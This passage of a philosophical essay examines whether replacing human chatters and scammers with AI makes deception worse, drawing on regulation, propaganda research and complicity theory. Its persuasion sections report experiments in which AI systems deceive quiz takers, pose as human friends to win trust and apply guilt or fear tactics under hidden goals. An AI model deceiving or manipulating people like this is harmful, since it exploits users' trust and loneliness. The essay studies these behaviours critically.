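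Spillover may grow fastest of all, because it comes from people who see through a message. Those who fall for it don't know there was anything to distrust. In the table above, the number of victims triples, while the number of people who receive a dishonest message and don't fall for it rises from 950 to 99,851. Some of them will be slower to believe the next stranger who writes to them, even an honest one.

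Multiplying the number of exchanges by the average harm treats each exchange as separate, which is sometimes wrong. Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this by posting one message repeatedly from many accounts. The hundredth post in such a campaign also makes the other 99 more effective, so it adds more than a hundredth of the total harm.

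An agency that deceives 400 people a shift instead of 20 gives each of the other 380 a complaint they would not otherwise have had. This is true even if wrongs done to separate people don't add up, as the agency could object. The philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that one person's suffering and another's do not combine into a larger suffering that somebody undergoes.

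### Soundboard calls

American regulators faced a similar increase in telephone selling. Soundboard software lets a call-centre agent listen to a customer and respond with recorded clips, or break in to speak in person. According to the Cato Institute, the clips include phrases such as "I understand" and "yeah", and sometimes a statement that the agent is a real person using recordings. In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit listed the trade association's claims that the technology helped agents give accurate information, improved call centres' performance, and let people whose accent or disability made them hard to understand do the work.

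The FTC, the regulator in the Ashley Madison case, already restricted robocalls, which deliver a recorded message. From 2003, its rules required callers to connect anyone who answered to an agent within two seconds, and in 2008 it banned recorded sales calls to anyone who had not agreed to them in writing. Two of its reasons for the ban are relevant to replacing human staff. It thought that an unwanted call was much more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end", and that people received so many sales calls that they found even the first call from a new seller abusive.

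The telemarketing firm Call Assistant then asked the FTC's staff whether the ban covered soundboards. It assured them that a live agent heard everything the customer said and chose each reply. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, answered that on those facts the ban did not apply. She reasoned that robocalls turned the telephone into a one-way device for advertisements, but that soundboard customers were still having a conversation with a person.

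But some customers soon complained that the clips did not answer their questions, and others that nobody came on the line when they asked for a person, or that the call ended when they asked anything at all. FTC staff also found that agents were often handling several calls at once, and that firms were citing Greisman's letter as a defence against customers' lawsuits. In February 2016 a trade-group representative told the staff that no call centre would use soundboards if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because the equipment would not make business sense.

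The representative was talking about calls per agent, so a call centre could in principle have made the same number of calls with fewer staff. But the representative also frankly explained why firms buy such equipment, and that explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the voice had changed.

In November 2016 Greisman withdrew the letter. She now thought the ban did apply, because a soundboard call plainly delivers a recorded message. This reading would cover even a careful agent on a single call. Scale was also part of her reasoning. Her earlier advice had treated the soundboard as a stand-in for the agent's own voice, she explained, but companies were routinely using soundboards to hold separate conversations with several customers at once, which nobody can do with their own voice.

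The trade association sued, and in April 2017 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the new letter in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission*. The judge rejected the argument that the FTC should have consulted the public first. He also found that the rule did not violate free speech by letting charities play recordings without written consent to past donors but not to strangers. A year later the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, set that decision aside and dismissed the case. Two of the three judges held that the association could not yet challenge the letter because it came from staff and was not a final FTC decision. They did not rule on whether Greisman had read the ban correctly.

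Soundboard callers did no better under a separate federal law on telephone calls, which customers can enforce by suing. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Yodel Petition Comments*, a court held that calls by a soundboard firm called Yodel needed the customers' consent. Yodel and its client, NorthStar Alarm, petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers that law. In December 2020, in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*, the FCC denied both petitions because having a live agent choose the clips did not exempt a call from the rule on recorded voices.

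The dispute has since extended to AI voices. In September 2026 the FCC was inviting comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, an advocacy group, to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including calls in an AI-generated voice. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, opposed the petition on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, arguing that it would bring more unwanted calls and that the voices could imitate well-known people.

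Soundboards are a good parallel for chat tools such as ChatPersona, with which one person clicked through hundreds of conversations. But many of the complaints about soundboard calls were about bad conversations, caused by agents who were too busy to listen. An AI that replies sensibly to everyone would not provoke those complaints, however many people it talked to. The FTC's 2008 point about the volume of calls would still apply, but that point was about intrusion, and a fan who has subscribed to a performer can hardly complain that the performer's messages intrude.

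### A propaganda site before and after AI

The soundboard dispute is evidence about motives, but DC Weekly provides better evidence on output. This website posed as an American news outlet and listed journalists who did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian influence campaign, which used the site to plant invented stories among ordinary news. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

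Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after its operators adopted AI. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the original site's name with their own. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles taken largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by accident. In one note, the model described the article's tone as cynical towards the US government and NATO.

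The researchers examined the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before. The researchers compared against the busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They then had 880 American adults read articles from the site about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. In terms of the formula, the number of articles went up and the effect of each one on a reader hardly changed.

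The study also reports a wider range of topics, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the articles' content into 28 topics, then calculated an entropy score, which is zero for an article about one topic and higher for an article that mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This score measures the mix of topics within an article, so a site with a thousand articles, each on a different subject, would score zero. The operators also began drawing on a wider set of sources, which is better evidence of breadth. Guns, crime and international news featured more heavily after the switch, and American domestic news less.

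DC Weekly's operators had been copying articles rather than writing them, so AI did not replace human writers there. Copying was already one of the cheapest ways to fill a website, so AI probably saved little per article. The operators' costs are unknown, however, and something else about the operation may have changed in the same week as the switch to AI. The main gain was that AI let them take reports from mainstream outlets and add the slant themselves, whereas copying had limited them to outlets that already had the right slant. The study counts articles rather than readers. Most of the articles were there to make the site look genuine, so publishing 2.4 times as many did not necessarily deceive 2.4 times as many people.

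### When more of the same becomes something else

If AI increases the amount of deception, it may also change the kind of wrong involved. The philosopher Sissela Bok gave a reason to think so in *Lying* (1978). She compared trust to the air and water that a community shares. When liars damage it, the whole community suffers, including people nobody has lied to. She thought that liars usually consider only their own lie and its immediate effects, but many lies that each do very little harm can together do a lot.

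Some of this harm appears only once deception becomes common enough. Suppose a woman on a dating site answers a message only if she thinks it more likely than not that a real man wrote it. When 10% of the messages are fake, she answers the plausible ones and is occasionally fooled. When 40% are fake, she is more careful but still answers. At 60%, she stops answering strangers, and so does everyone who follows the same rule. An honest man who then joins the site gets no replies from them, even though nobody has deceived him.

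Until fake messages become so common that readers give up on the site, the senders wrong the women they fool. After that, they have also ruined a place where people used to meet, which is a different wrong with different victims. Most senders could truthfully say that the site would have collapsed without their own messages. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain worse by an amount too small to notice. He thought each torturer acted wrongly, because together they cause agony. With human writers, it might take a thousand agencies to make readers give up. One agency with software might do it alone, and then it couldn't say that its own messages made no difference.

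Maner's bank programmer raises the same problem with money. The programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts, which comes to $6,000 a year and costs each customer six cents. No thief could profitably do this by hand. Maner called the scheme unusual because moving the half-cent costs the thief practically nothing, the program needs no attention once it is running, and nobody loses anything that matters to them.

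A programmer who takes six cents from each of 100,000 bank customers has stolen $6,000. Rounding the wrong done to each customer down to zero would make the total zero, which can't be right. It makes more sense to count one theft of $6,000, because the programmer made one decision and carried out one plan. The same goes for an agency that sets up a bot to tell every subscriber "I was just thinking about you". Each fan who believes it may have lost very little, but the agency has decided once to mislead all of them, and that decision is more serious than a chatter's white lie to a regular. Fans who go on to spend money lose much more than six cents, so the comparison understates the case against agencies that use the message to sell.

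Courts have already dealt with a practice that people tolerated mainly because it was expensive. American police have long been free to follow a suspect's car on public roads, but they rarely tried to do so secretly for a month because it would take a team of officers. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had tracked a man's car for 28 days with a satellite device fixed underneath it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government because the officers had interfered with his property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices who would have decided the case on different grounds, said that before computers the main protection for privacy had been practical, since long surveillance was difficult and costly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained months of a suspect's phone location records, a majority of the court also noted how cheap and easy such tracking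 was, and required a warrant.

These judges thought that people had relied on the cost of following a car, and needed a rule once that cost had gone. None of them thought the practice had been wrong all along. So an acceptable practice can become unacceptable when it becomes cheap. Hidden chatters were never clearly acceptable, which makes the case for a new rule stronger. The parallel is weaker in one respect. A month of somebody's movements reveals things that no single journey does, such as weekly visits to a clinic. Deceiving 400 fans separately doesn't obviously produce anything of that kind, apart from the damage to trust.

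### Why the extra messages might not matter

Defenders sometimes answer, with some justification, that deception was an industry long before AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing posts, memes and fake personas around the 2016 American election. At its height it published almost 1,000 pieces a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about how much effect this had.

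The 400 people produced a thousand pieces a week, or two and a half each. The Russian government could afford to employ that many people, as could some criminal gangs. AI probably adds least for organizations like these and most for somebody with a laptop and a few hundred dollars, who could not have hired even four people. So although industrial deception existed before AI, its history doesn't show that the amount will stay the same.

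Another reply is that people have only so much attention. If a lonely man spends two hours an evening on messages and ten agencies write to him instead of one, they mostly compete for the same two hours and the same money. This is a good reason not to count every extra message as an extra deception. It applies to DC Weekly, where output more than doubled but nobody knows whether readership did.

It works less well where deceivers can reach people they used to ignore. Koorimannil's targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. He gave his interview in Malayalam, his native language, and presumably relied on the software to write to most of them. Before such software, few scammers would have had a reason to hire someone who could write romantic messages in Kyrgyz, so scams were not already taking up these people's attention. Where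 people's attention is already taken up, dishonest messages crowd out honest ones, which adds to the spillover.

The most hopeful reply is that people will learn to be more suspicious. That would lower the chance of success and make conversations that were profitable at 2 cents each unprofitable. In the illustrative population, the 99,000 people who were hard to fool would become unprofitable to target again if their success rate fell from 0.1% to just under 0.02%. Email spam roughly followed this pattern. The messages never stopped, but most people learned to ignore them and filters caught the rest.

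Public suspicion offsets cheaper scams only if it cuts success rates as much as software cuts costs. If running a scam becomes 90% cheaper, people must become ten times harder to fool just to keep the scammer's cost per victim the same. Suspicion also harms honest people. A woman who stops answering strangers avoids fake men but never meets the real ones, and a performer who writes her own messages has to convince fans who no longer believe anybody.

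There is little sign yet that people are becoming suspicious enough. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's study still took AI-written messages at face value in mid-2025. KSL reports that losses to romance scams rose 38% last year. Some of that rise may come from more victims reporting the scams, but one wouldn't expect it if most people had learned to ignore such messages.

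## Personalization and the power to persuade

If an agency replaced its chatters with software that was better at convincing each fan, the second premise of the nothing-new argument would be false, even if the software wrote to the same fans as often as before. Luc Jaris claimed that his bot was better in this way, and experiments can test whether AI persuades more effectively than human staff. Whether a deception becomes more wrong when it works better is a moral question that needs its own argument.

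### Memory, mirroring and constant contact

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to store what the recipient said and supply it again with each new message. Gilad Gressel and colleagues built a system of this kind to imitate a romance scammer for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Every morning it assembled a file with the invented person's life story, the aims for that day, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the last 20 messages in full. The system added new messages to the file as they arrived, and the model used the whole file to write each reply.

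Agencies do something similar by hand when they keep notes on each fan for the next shift. But the notes contain only what an earlier chatter thought worth writing down, and a chatter with four inboxes may read only the top line. The software summarizes every day for every fan and uses the whole file even for a good-night message. It still makes mistakes. Gressel's system sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants readily accepted forgetfulness as an excuse.

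Software can also copy the way a person writes. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, describes a user who wrote "lol" and mentioned an earlier conversation. The AI's answer began "LOL, of course I remember!" Other participants' chatbots called them "mate" or "brother". A good chatter does this too, but chatters working different shifts will each do it slightly differently.

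An agency can staff an inbox around the clock, but a chatter has to decide which waiting fan to answer first. Software can answer them all and restart conversations that have lapsed. After a long silence, Gressel's system used a second model to judge whether the participant seemed open to talking more, and if so, it sent a light message to check in.

Memory may matter less than regular contact. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants, the AI had summaries of their earlier conversations; for others, it had a profile from a long questionnaire; for the rest, it had neither. People felt closer to the AI with each session, by about the same amount in all three groups. Those whose AI had a memory disclosed slightly more about themselves (an average of 3.34 disclosures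 against 3.04), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they did not report having been more open. Users of companion chatbots interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) also described sharing more over time with a companion that remembered them.

All these people knew they were talking to software. A fan who thinks a woman has remembered his dog's name may take it as a sign of affection, so memory could have a larger effect in a deceptive chat than it had for them.

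### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel's team tested their system on volunteers, drawn mainly from a university community. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was the AI, but the participant believed that both were human.

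The partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed the same broad plan, which the researchers adapted from scammers' manuals but kept platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a real scammer would recommend.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human, based on their average score across three questionnaires about trust and connection (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). Its leads on seeming reliable (p = 0.076) and on a scale designed for online trust (p = 0.085) could more easily be due to chance. When the partners asked participants to install an app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

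Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". Another had suspected it was an AI but accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects. After learning the truth, this participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. The question was also easier by then, because participants knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two. A fan has only one performer's messages to judge from, and nobody has told him to look for an AI.

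The study is weak support for the claim that AI deceives better than paid staff. Its sample was small, with only 22 people left after 10 of the 32 who enrolled withdrew. The researchers say the withdrawals were due to time or interest and had nothing to do with the study itself, but anyone who lost interest because the AI was dull would also be missing from the results.

The installation rates of 46% for the AI and 18% for the human are less impressive as counts, about ten and four of 22 people. Because the same people received both requests, a gap of six reaches the usual standard of significance only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, on different pretexts, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

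The human partners had six hours of training and took part as a work duty. Gressel's team points out that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat, so they would probably do better. A typical fan chatter is somewhere in between, working a full shift every day with a script and a sales target, but answering several men at once. Unlike fans, participants had to keep chatting. The experiment also does not show whether the AI won trust by writing better or by writing more.

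### What the larger studies measured

Larger experiments mostly concern facts, politics or money, so they resemble a fan chat less, but their results depend much less on chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring deception. In its main study of 1,242 participants, people took a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human persuaders earned more if they succeeded.

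When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, compared with 62.4% for those with a deceptive human and 55.1% for those with a deceptive Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude's confidence helped, since it used more words such as "completely". Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders.

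Claude's initial lead of about 13 percentage points did not last. It shrank by roughly one point with each further question, while the humans' success rate held steady. After quiz takers saw Claude argue against an answer they were sure of, they went along with it less often, but they did not become warier of humans who did the same. This wariness might protect a fan less than a quiz taker, because a fan cannot check whether the performer really missed him.

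Agencies sell closeness more than answers, and Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) measured closeness in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They had 492 German students answer questions about themselves and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Real students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and an AI playing invented students had written the others. When the questions were deeply personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-point scale. After small talk there was no reliable difference.

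Everyone with the same partner read the same replies, so personalization cannot explain the result. The AI's characters talked more about themselves and their feelings, and participants felt closer to partners who did so. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage over a human chatter, because the real students were presumably describing their own lives, while both the AI and a chatter can make up whatever confessions suit the question.

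*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier studies, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. It found only one study that had personalized the AI's messages, and most of the studies had tested a single message rather than a conversation.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) helped increase interest in personalization by reporting that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's personalities. Three later experiments compared an AI that had information about the person it was persuading with the same AI without it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged short debates between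 900 people and either a human or an AI opponent (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 investors to rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026).

| Study | What the AI knew | What the researchers measured | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
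| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographic facts | Shift in political opinion on a 100-point scale | 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics | Agreement with the opponent after a debate | Odds 48.7% higher, but possibly chance |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic facts and personal values | Share of investors who changed their ranking | From 35.0% to 59.2% |

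Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because correcting a calculation error changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. GPT-4 with personal facts was still more persuasive than its human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Humans who received the same facts did no better than humans who did not, so a file on a recipient may help software more than it helps a human chatter.

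Rahman and colleagues found the largest gain from personalization. Their AI used the same evidence in every version, but one version tailored its arguments to the investor's circumstances and values. Investors who received these arguments felt more influenced, yet did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more likely to be right. Copying an investor's manner of writing, with words such as "lol" and "mate", had no reliable effect on decisions. All three stocks were reasonable choices, so an investor's own priorities could decide between them. A fan deciding whether to buy a video is in a similar position, whereas people discussing politics often already have firm opinions.

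But other studies found less benefit from personalization. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an experiment with 407 people, Yazan (2026) found that an AI arguing against expert advice was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not adapt to the user's context. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and that appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Human chatters make that mistake when they confuse one fan with another, and software that keeps a separate file on each fan should make it less often.

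Together, the studies suggest that an AI is probably somewhat better than an ordinary worker at deceiving a stranger, at least early on. In the quiz, Claude's deceptions succeeded about 29% more often than the humans' did, a modest gain compared with the fall in costs.

### Using what a lonely man has said

If an AI does persuade better, whether each message is more wrong depends partly on how the AI persuades. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing people by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. They treat deception as one way of doing this. But it is also possible to manipulate people without giving them a false belief.

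Suppose a performer who writes her own messages knows that a divorced fan is lowest on Sunday nights, when his children have gone back to their mother. Every Sunday at ten she tells him that she is thinking of him and has a new video for $30. Both statements are true, so she has not deceived him, but she has picked the hour when he is least able to say no. An agency that passes off an old video as new to a cheerful fan deceives him without exploiting any particular weakness. An agency that falsely tells lonely men that the performer misses them deceives them and exploits their loneliness.

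*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that manipulation is objectionable because it fails to respect a person's autonomy and because it may cause harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues similarly distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate another person, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. This distinction helps to assess whether making a message more effective also makes it more wrong.

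Suppose two agencies each offer 100 fans the old video from the earlier example for $30, as if it were new. The first agency's chatters write clumsily, and 10 fans buy the video. The second agency's software writes well, and 20 buy it. The better writing produces ten more victims, much as writing to more people would, but no buyer has a stronger complaint than another.

Suppose both agencies succeed in deceiving the same fan with the same lie. One sends the message to everybody on a Tuesday afternoon. The other uses software to infer from the fan's chats that he spends most when he feels abandoned, so it waits until Sunday night and adds that the performer is feeling ignored. He loses $30 either way, but the second agency has wronged him more because it used what he had confided against him. It would have wronged him more even if he had seen through the message and kept his money.

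A high success rate therefore does not by itself make a message more wrong, but exploiting a weakness does, and that may be why the rate is high. The first example also simplifies real life by having every buyer lose exactly $30. A fan who trusts more deeply usually has more to lose, like the participant who learned that a new friend had never existed. An agency that knows this and still chooses the more convincing software is exposing him to a worse injury, which makes its conduct worse as well as the result.

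There is some evidence about whether AI persuades by exploiting people's weaknesses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards instead. The AI always had a hidden goal, and in one version the researchers also told it to use tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it, but it changed people's minds about equally often. In the conversations about investments and health supplements, the instruction made the AI more persuasive on some measures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less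 accurate.

Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from fluent, confident and sometimes false statements, as in the example of the two agencies whose messages differed only in how well they were written. But these experiments did not follow lonely people for months while a system learned which evenings they spent alone. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) warns that chatbots can use what people say to find and exploit their weaknesses in real time, and that lonely people are among those at greatest risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple studies have found that AI products optimized for engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence.

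Human staff were already exploiting loneliness deliberately, sometimes on the instructions of an agency's manual. A bot trained on which messages sell may learn to write to men when they are lonely, even if no one at the agency asked for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that AI systems might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

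The law does little to protect a fan from the process itself. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Selling a lonely man a $30 video on a Sunday night would probably not meet that threshold.

### The gifted seducer

An agency could object that some people have always been able to do this. A skilled seducer remembers everything a widow says, picks up her phrases and calls when she is likely to be loneliest. He may well do this better than any chatbot.

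The objection is right that the wrong is the same in kind. A man who exploits a widow's grief wrongs her at least as much as a program that does the same, and perhaps more, because he understands what he is doing to her. A manipulative message therefore does not become worse merely because software wrote it.

But the second premise of the nothing-new argument is about substitution, so the relevant comparison is with the workers the software replaced. Hardly any of those low-paid, scripted workers were great seducers. If the software writes to fans as a gifted seducer would, it changes what happens to them, even though a gifted human could have done the same.

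If an agency employed exceptional people, the premise may be true, and replacing them could even make the deception less effective. Jaris preferred human chatters for fans with particular tastes. Insiders told Gressel's team that scam compounds leave the final request for money to their most skilled staff.

Suppose an agency employs 50 chatters with four fans each, and one of the chatters is an expert at finding and using fans' weaknesses. If the agency replaces all 50 with software as good as that chatter, four fans are roughly where they were and the other 196 are worse off. These figures are invented, and the experiments have not shown that software is as good as the best chatter.

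## Complicity before and after the staff are replaced

When an agency replaces 50 chatters with software, 50 people stop helping it deceive its fans. Someone who knowingly helps another person do wrong usually shares responsibility for it, which philosophers call complicity. The replacement also brings in new helpers, such as the firm that sells the software. The nothing-new argument leaves out both groups because it compares only the messages.

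### What makes a helper complicit

Contributing to a wrong, knowing about it and wanting it to succeed all usually count against a helper. Philosophers disagree about which of these are necessary for complicity.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks common sense excuses too many people. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people grow up assuming that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Suppose 14 chatters share a performer's inbox, and any one of them could call in sick without the agency losing a sale. Each can truthfully say that the fans would have been deceived anyway, so on these assumptions none of the 14 is accountable.

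Kutz replaces both assumptions with what he calls the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for what they do together, whatever difference that person made. Participating means doing one's own part with the group's aim in mind. In Kutz's example, one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, and afterwards each can say that "we" had a picnic. Similarly, a night-shift chatter who warms up a fan for the morning shift can say "we sold him $200 of videos", though she sold none herself.

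Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin developed a different account in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In an article written with Goodin, Lepora (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong, which has to be causal or at least potentially causal. Helpers need not share the wrongdoer's aims, and they can be complicit to a greater or lesser degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their measure as a formula:

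blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution includes how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm and whether the helper took part in the planning.

In this example, with invented scores from 0 to 1, deceiving a fan has a badness of 0.5. A chatter who badly needs the job scores 0.4 for responsibility, 0.8 for contribution and 0.2 for shared purpose, so her blame is (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.24. A software vendor under no pressure scores 1 for responsibility, 0.5 for contribution and 0.6 for shared purpose, so its blame is (1 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.6) = 0.85. The vendor is more to blame although it contributed less. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint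 is complicit but has a responsibility score of zero, and so is blameless.

The formula only helps show which factor matters in a given case. Its second half leaves out badness, so taken literally, the formula adds as much blame for sharing the purpose of a white lie as for sharing the purpose of a murder.

Kutz disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about someone who joins in but contributes nothing. Suppose a new chatter logs on for a night when no fan writes. Kutz would hold her accountable for the agency's deceptions because she has joined in them. Lepora and Goodin could count her readiness to answer as a small potential contribution. The two accounts also differ on someone who contributes without joining in, such as a translator who polishes the agency's scripts for a flat fee, knowing what they are for and not caring whether they work. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the translator is complicit.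 Kutz would first have to show that the translator meant to take part.

In one of Kutz's examples, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she would not bother to say this unless she already felt implicated.

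Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She proposes asking whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given the rules of the practice it belongs to. She developed this test for Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, but it also works for ordinary jobs. Fernando, a chatter who spoke to VICE, said that he liked the work because he was "very good with sales". He may well be, but a chatter cannot coherently describe the job as sales alone, because customers are paying for a conversation with the performer.

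### Performers, owners, chatters and suppliers

The agency owner is responsible for the deception as its principal, not as an accomplice, because the owner signs up the performer, sets the sales targets and approves the scripts. Owners can seldom plead ignorance either. An agency insider quoted in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans* explained how he lived with deceiving subscribers. He said they were "still getting what they want", just not from the person they thought, but added that he was not sure how to justify this.

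A performer who hires the agency knowing how it works is the owner's partner in the deception. Lepora and Goodin would call the two co-principals, like a gang's gunmen and getaway driver. Her name and pictures are essential to the scheme whether she supplies them willingly or is forced to. *BBC's OnlyFans* (Rigler, 2026) describes a documentary about exploitative managers, some aged just 18, and models who said they had been thrown down stairs. A performer who is forced to take part may bear no blame at all, and the agency is wronging her as well as the fans.

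A chatter who types "of course it's me" tells a lie, which is the chatter's own wrong, and also contributes to the agency's larger plan of making money from lonely men. "Technically, I'm scamming them," said the woman in the Philippines whom Vallance interviewed, explaining that she was only after the sale. Two former employees of Unruly Agency said in a 2021 lawsuit that their jobs required them to mislead fans, and one described the work as being a professional scammer. (Unruly denied the claims.) Since chatters often know that the work is deceptive, financial need is a better excuse for them than ignorance. Vallance's source took the work to support her family when their income fell.

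That excuse reduces her blame without removing it. She could have left, and later did, for an agency that paid better. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts an engineer who helps build an oppressive system as complicit even if her employer would dismiss her for refusing. How much the threat of dismissal excuses someone presumably depends on what they would have to live on afterwards.

OnlyFans provides the inbox and takes 20% of the proceeds. According to Vallance, it says that its business relationship is solely with the creator, which sounds much like Miriam's answer. The company almost certainly knows about chatters, since fans have sued it over them, though none of the cases has succeeded so far. But it provides the same inbox to performers who write their own messages, so its contribution is not specific to the deception. Lepora and Goodin call tacitly assenting to a wrong connivance.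 They treat it as complicity if it encourages the wrongdoer, as it would if agencies hired chatters because they expected OnlyFans to ignore the practice.

Vendors of chat software make a more specific contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who install and customise a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to the harm and may be blameless, but the consultants are co-principals. A vendor whose product imitates a named performer and sells her videos is more like the consultants. Reuters found that vendors advertise such software openly to agencies, while subscribers are left to assume that the performer is writing. Kyle Hartley of Botly evidently knew what the product did, since he told Reuters that he wanted fans to be able to seek companionship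 through creators "even though it is an AI talking for them".

ChatPersona's rule that a person must press "send" may keep its customers within the platform's terms, but it does not disclose the AI to fans. A vendor's blame also depends on its customers, though, and TechBriefly's *Your OnlyFans flirt might be AI* (2024) reports that ChatPersona's customers, about 6,000 in all, included individuals as well as agencies. A performer who reads her own messages and uses the tool to correct her spelling is not deceiving anyone.

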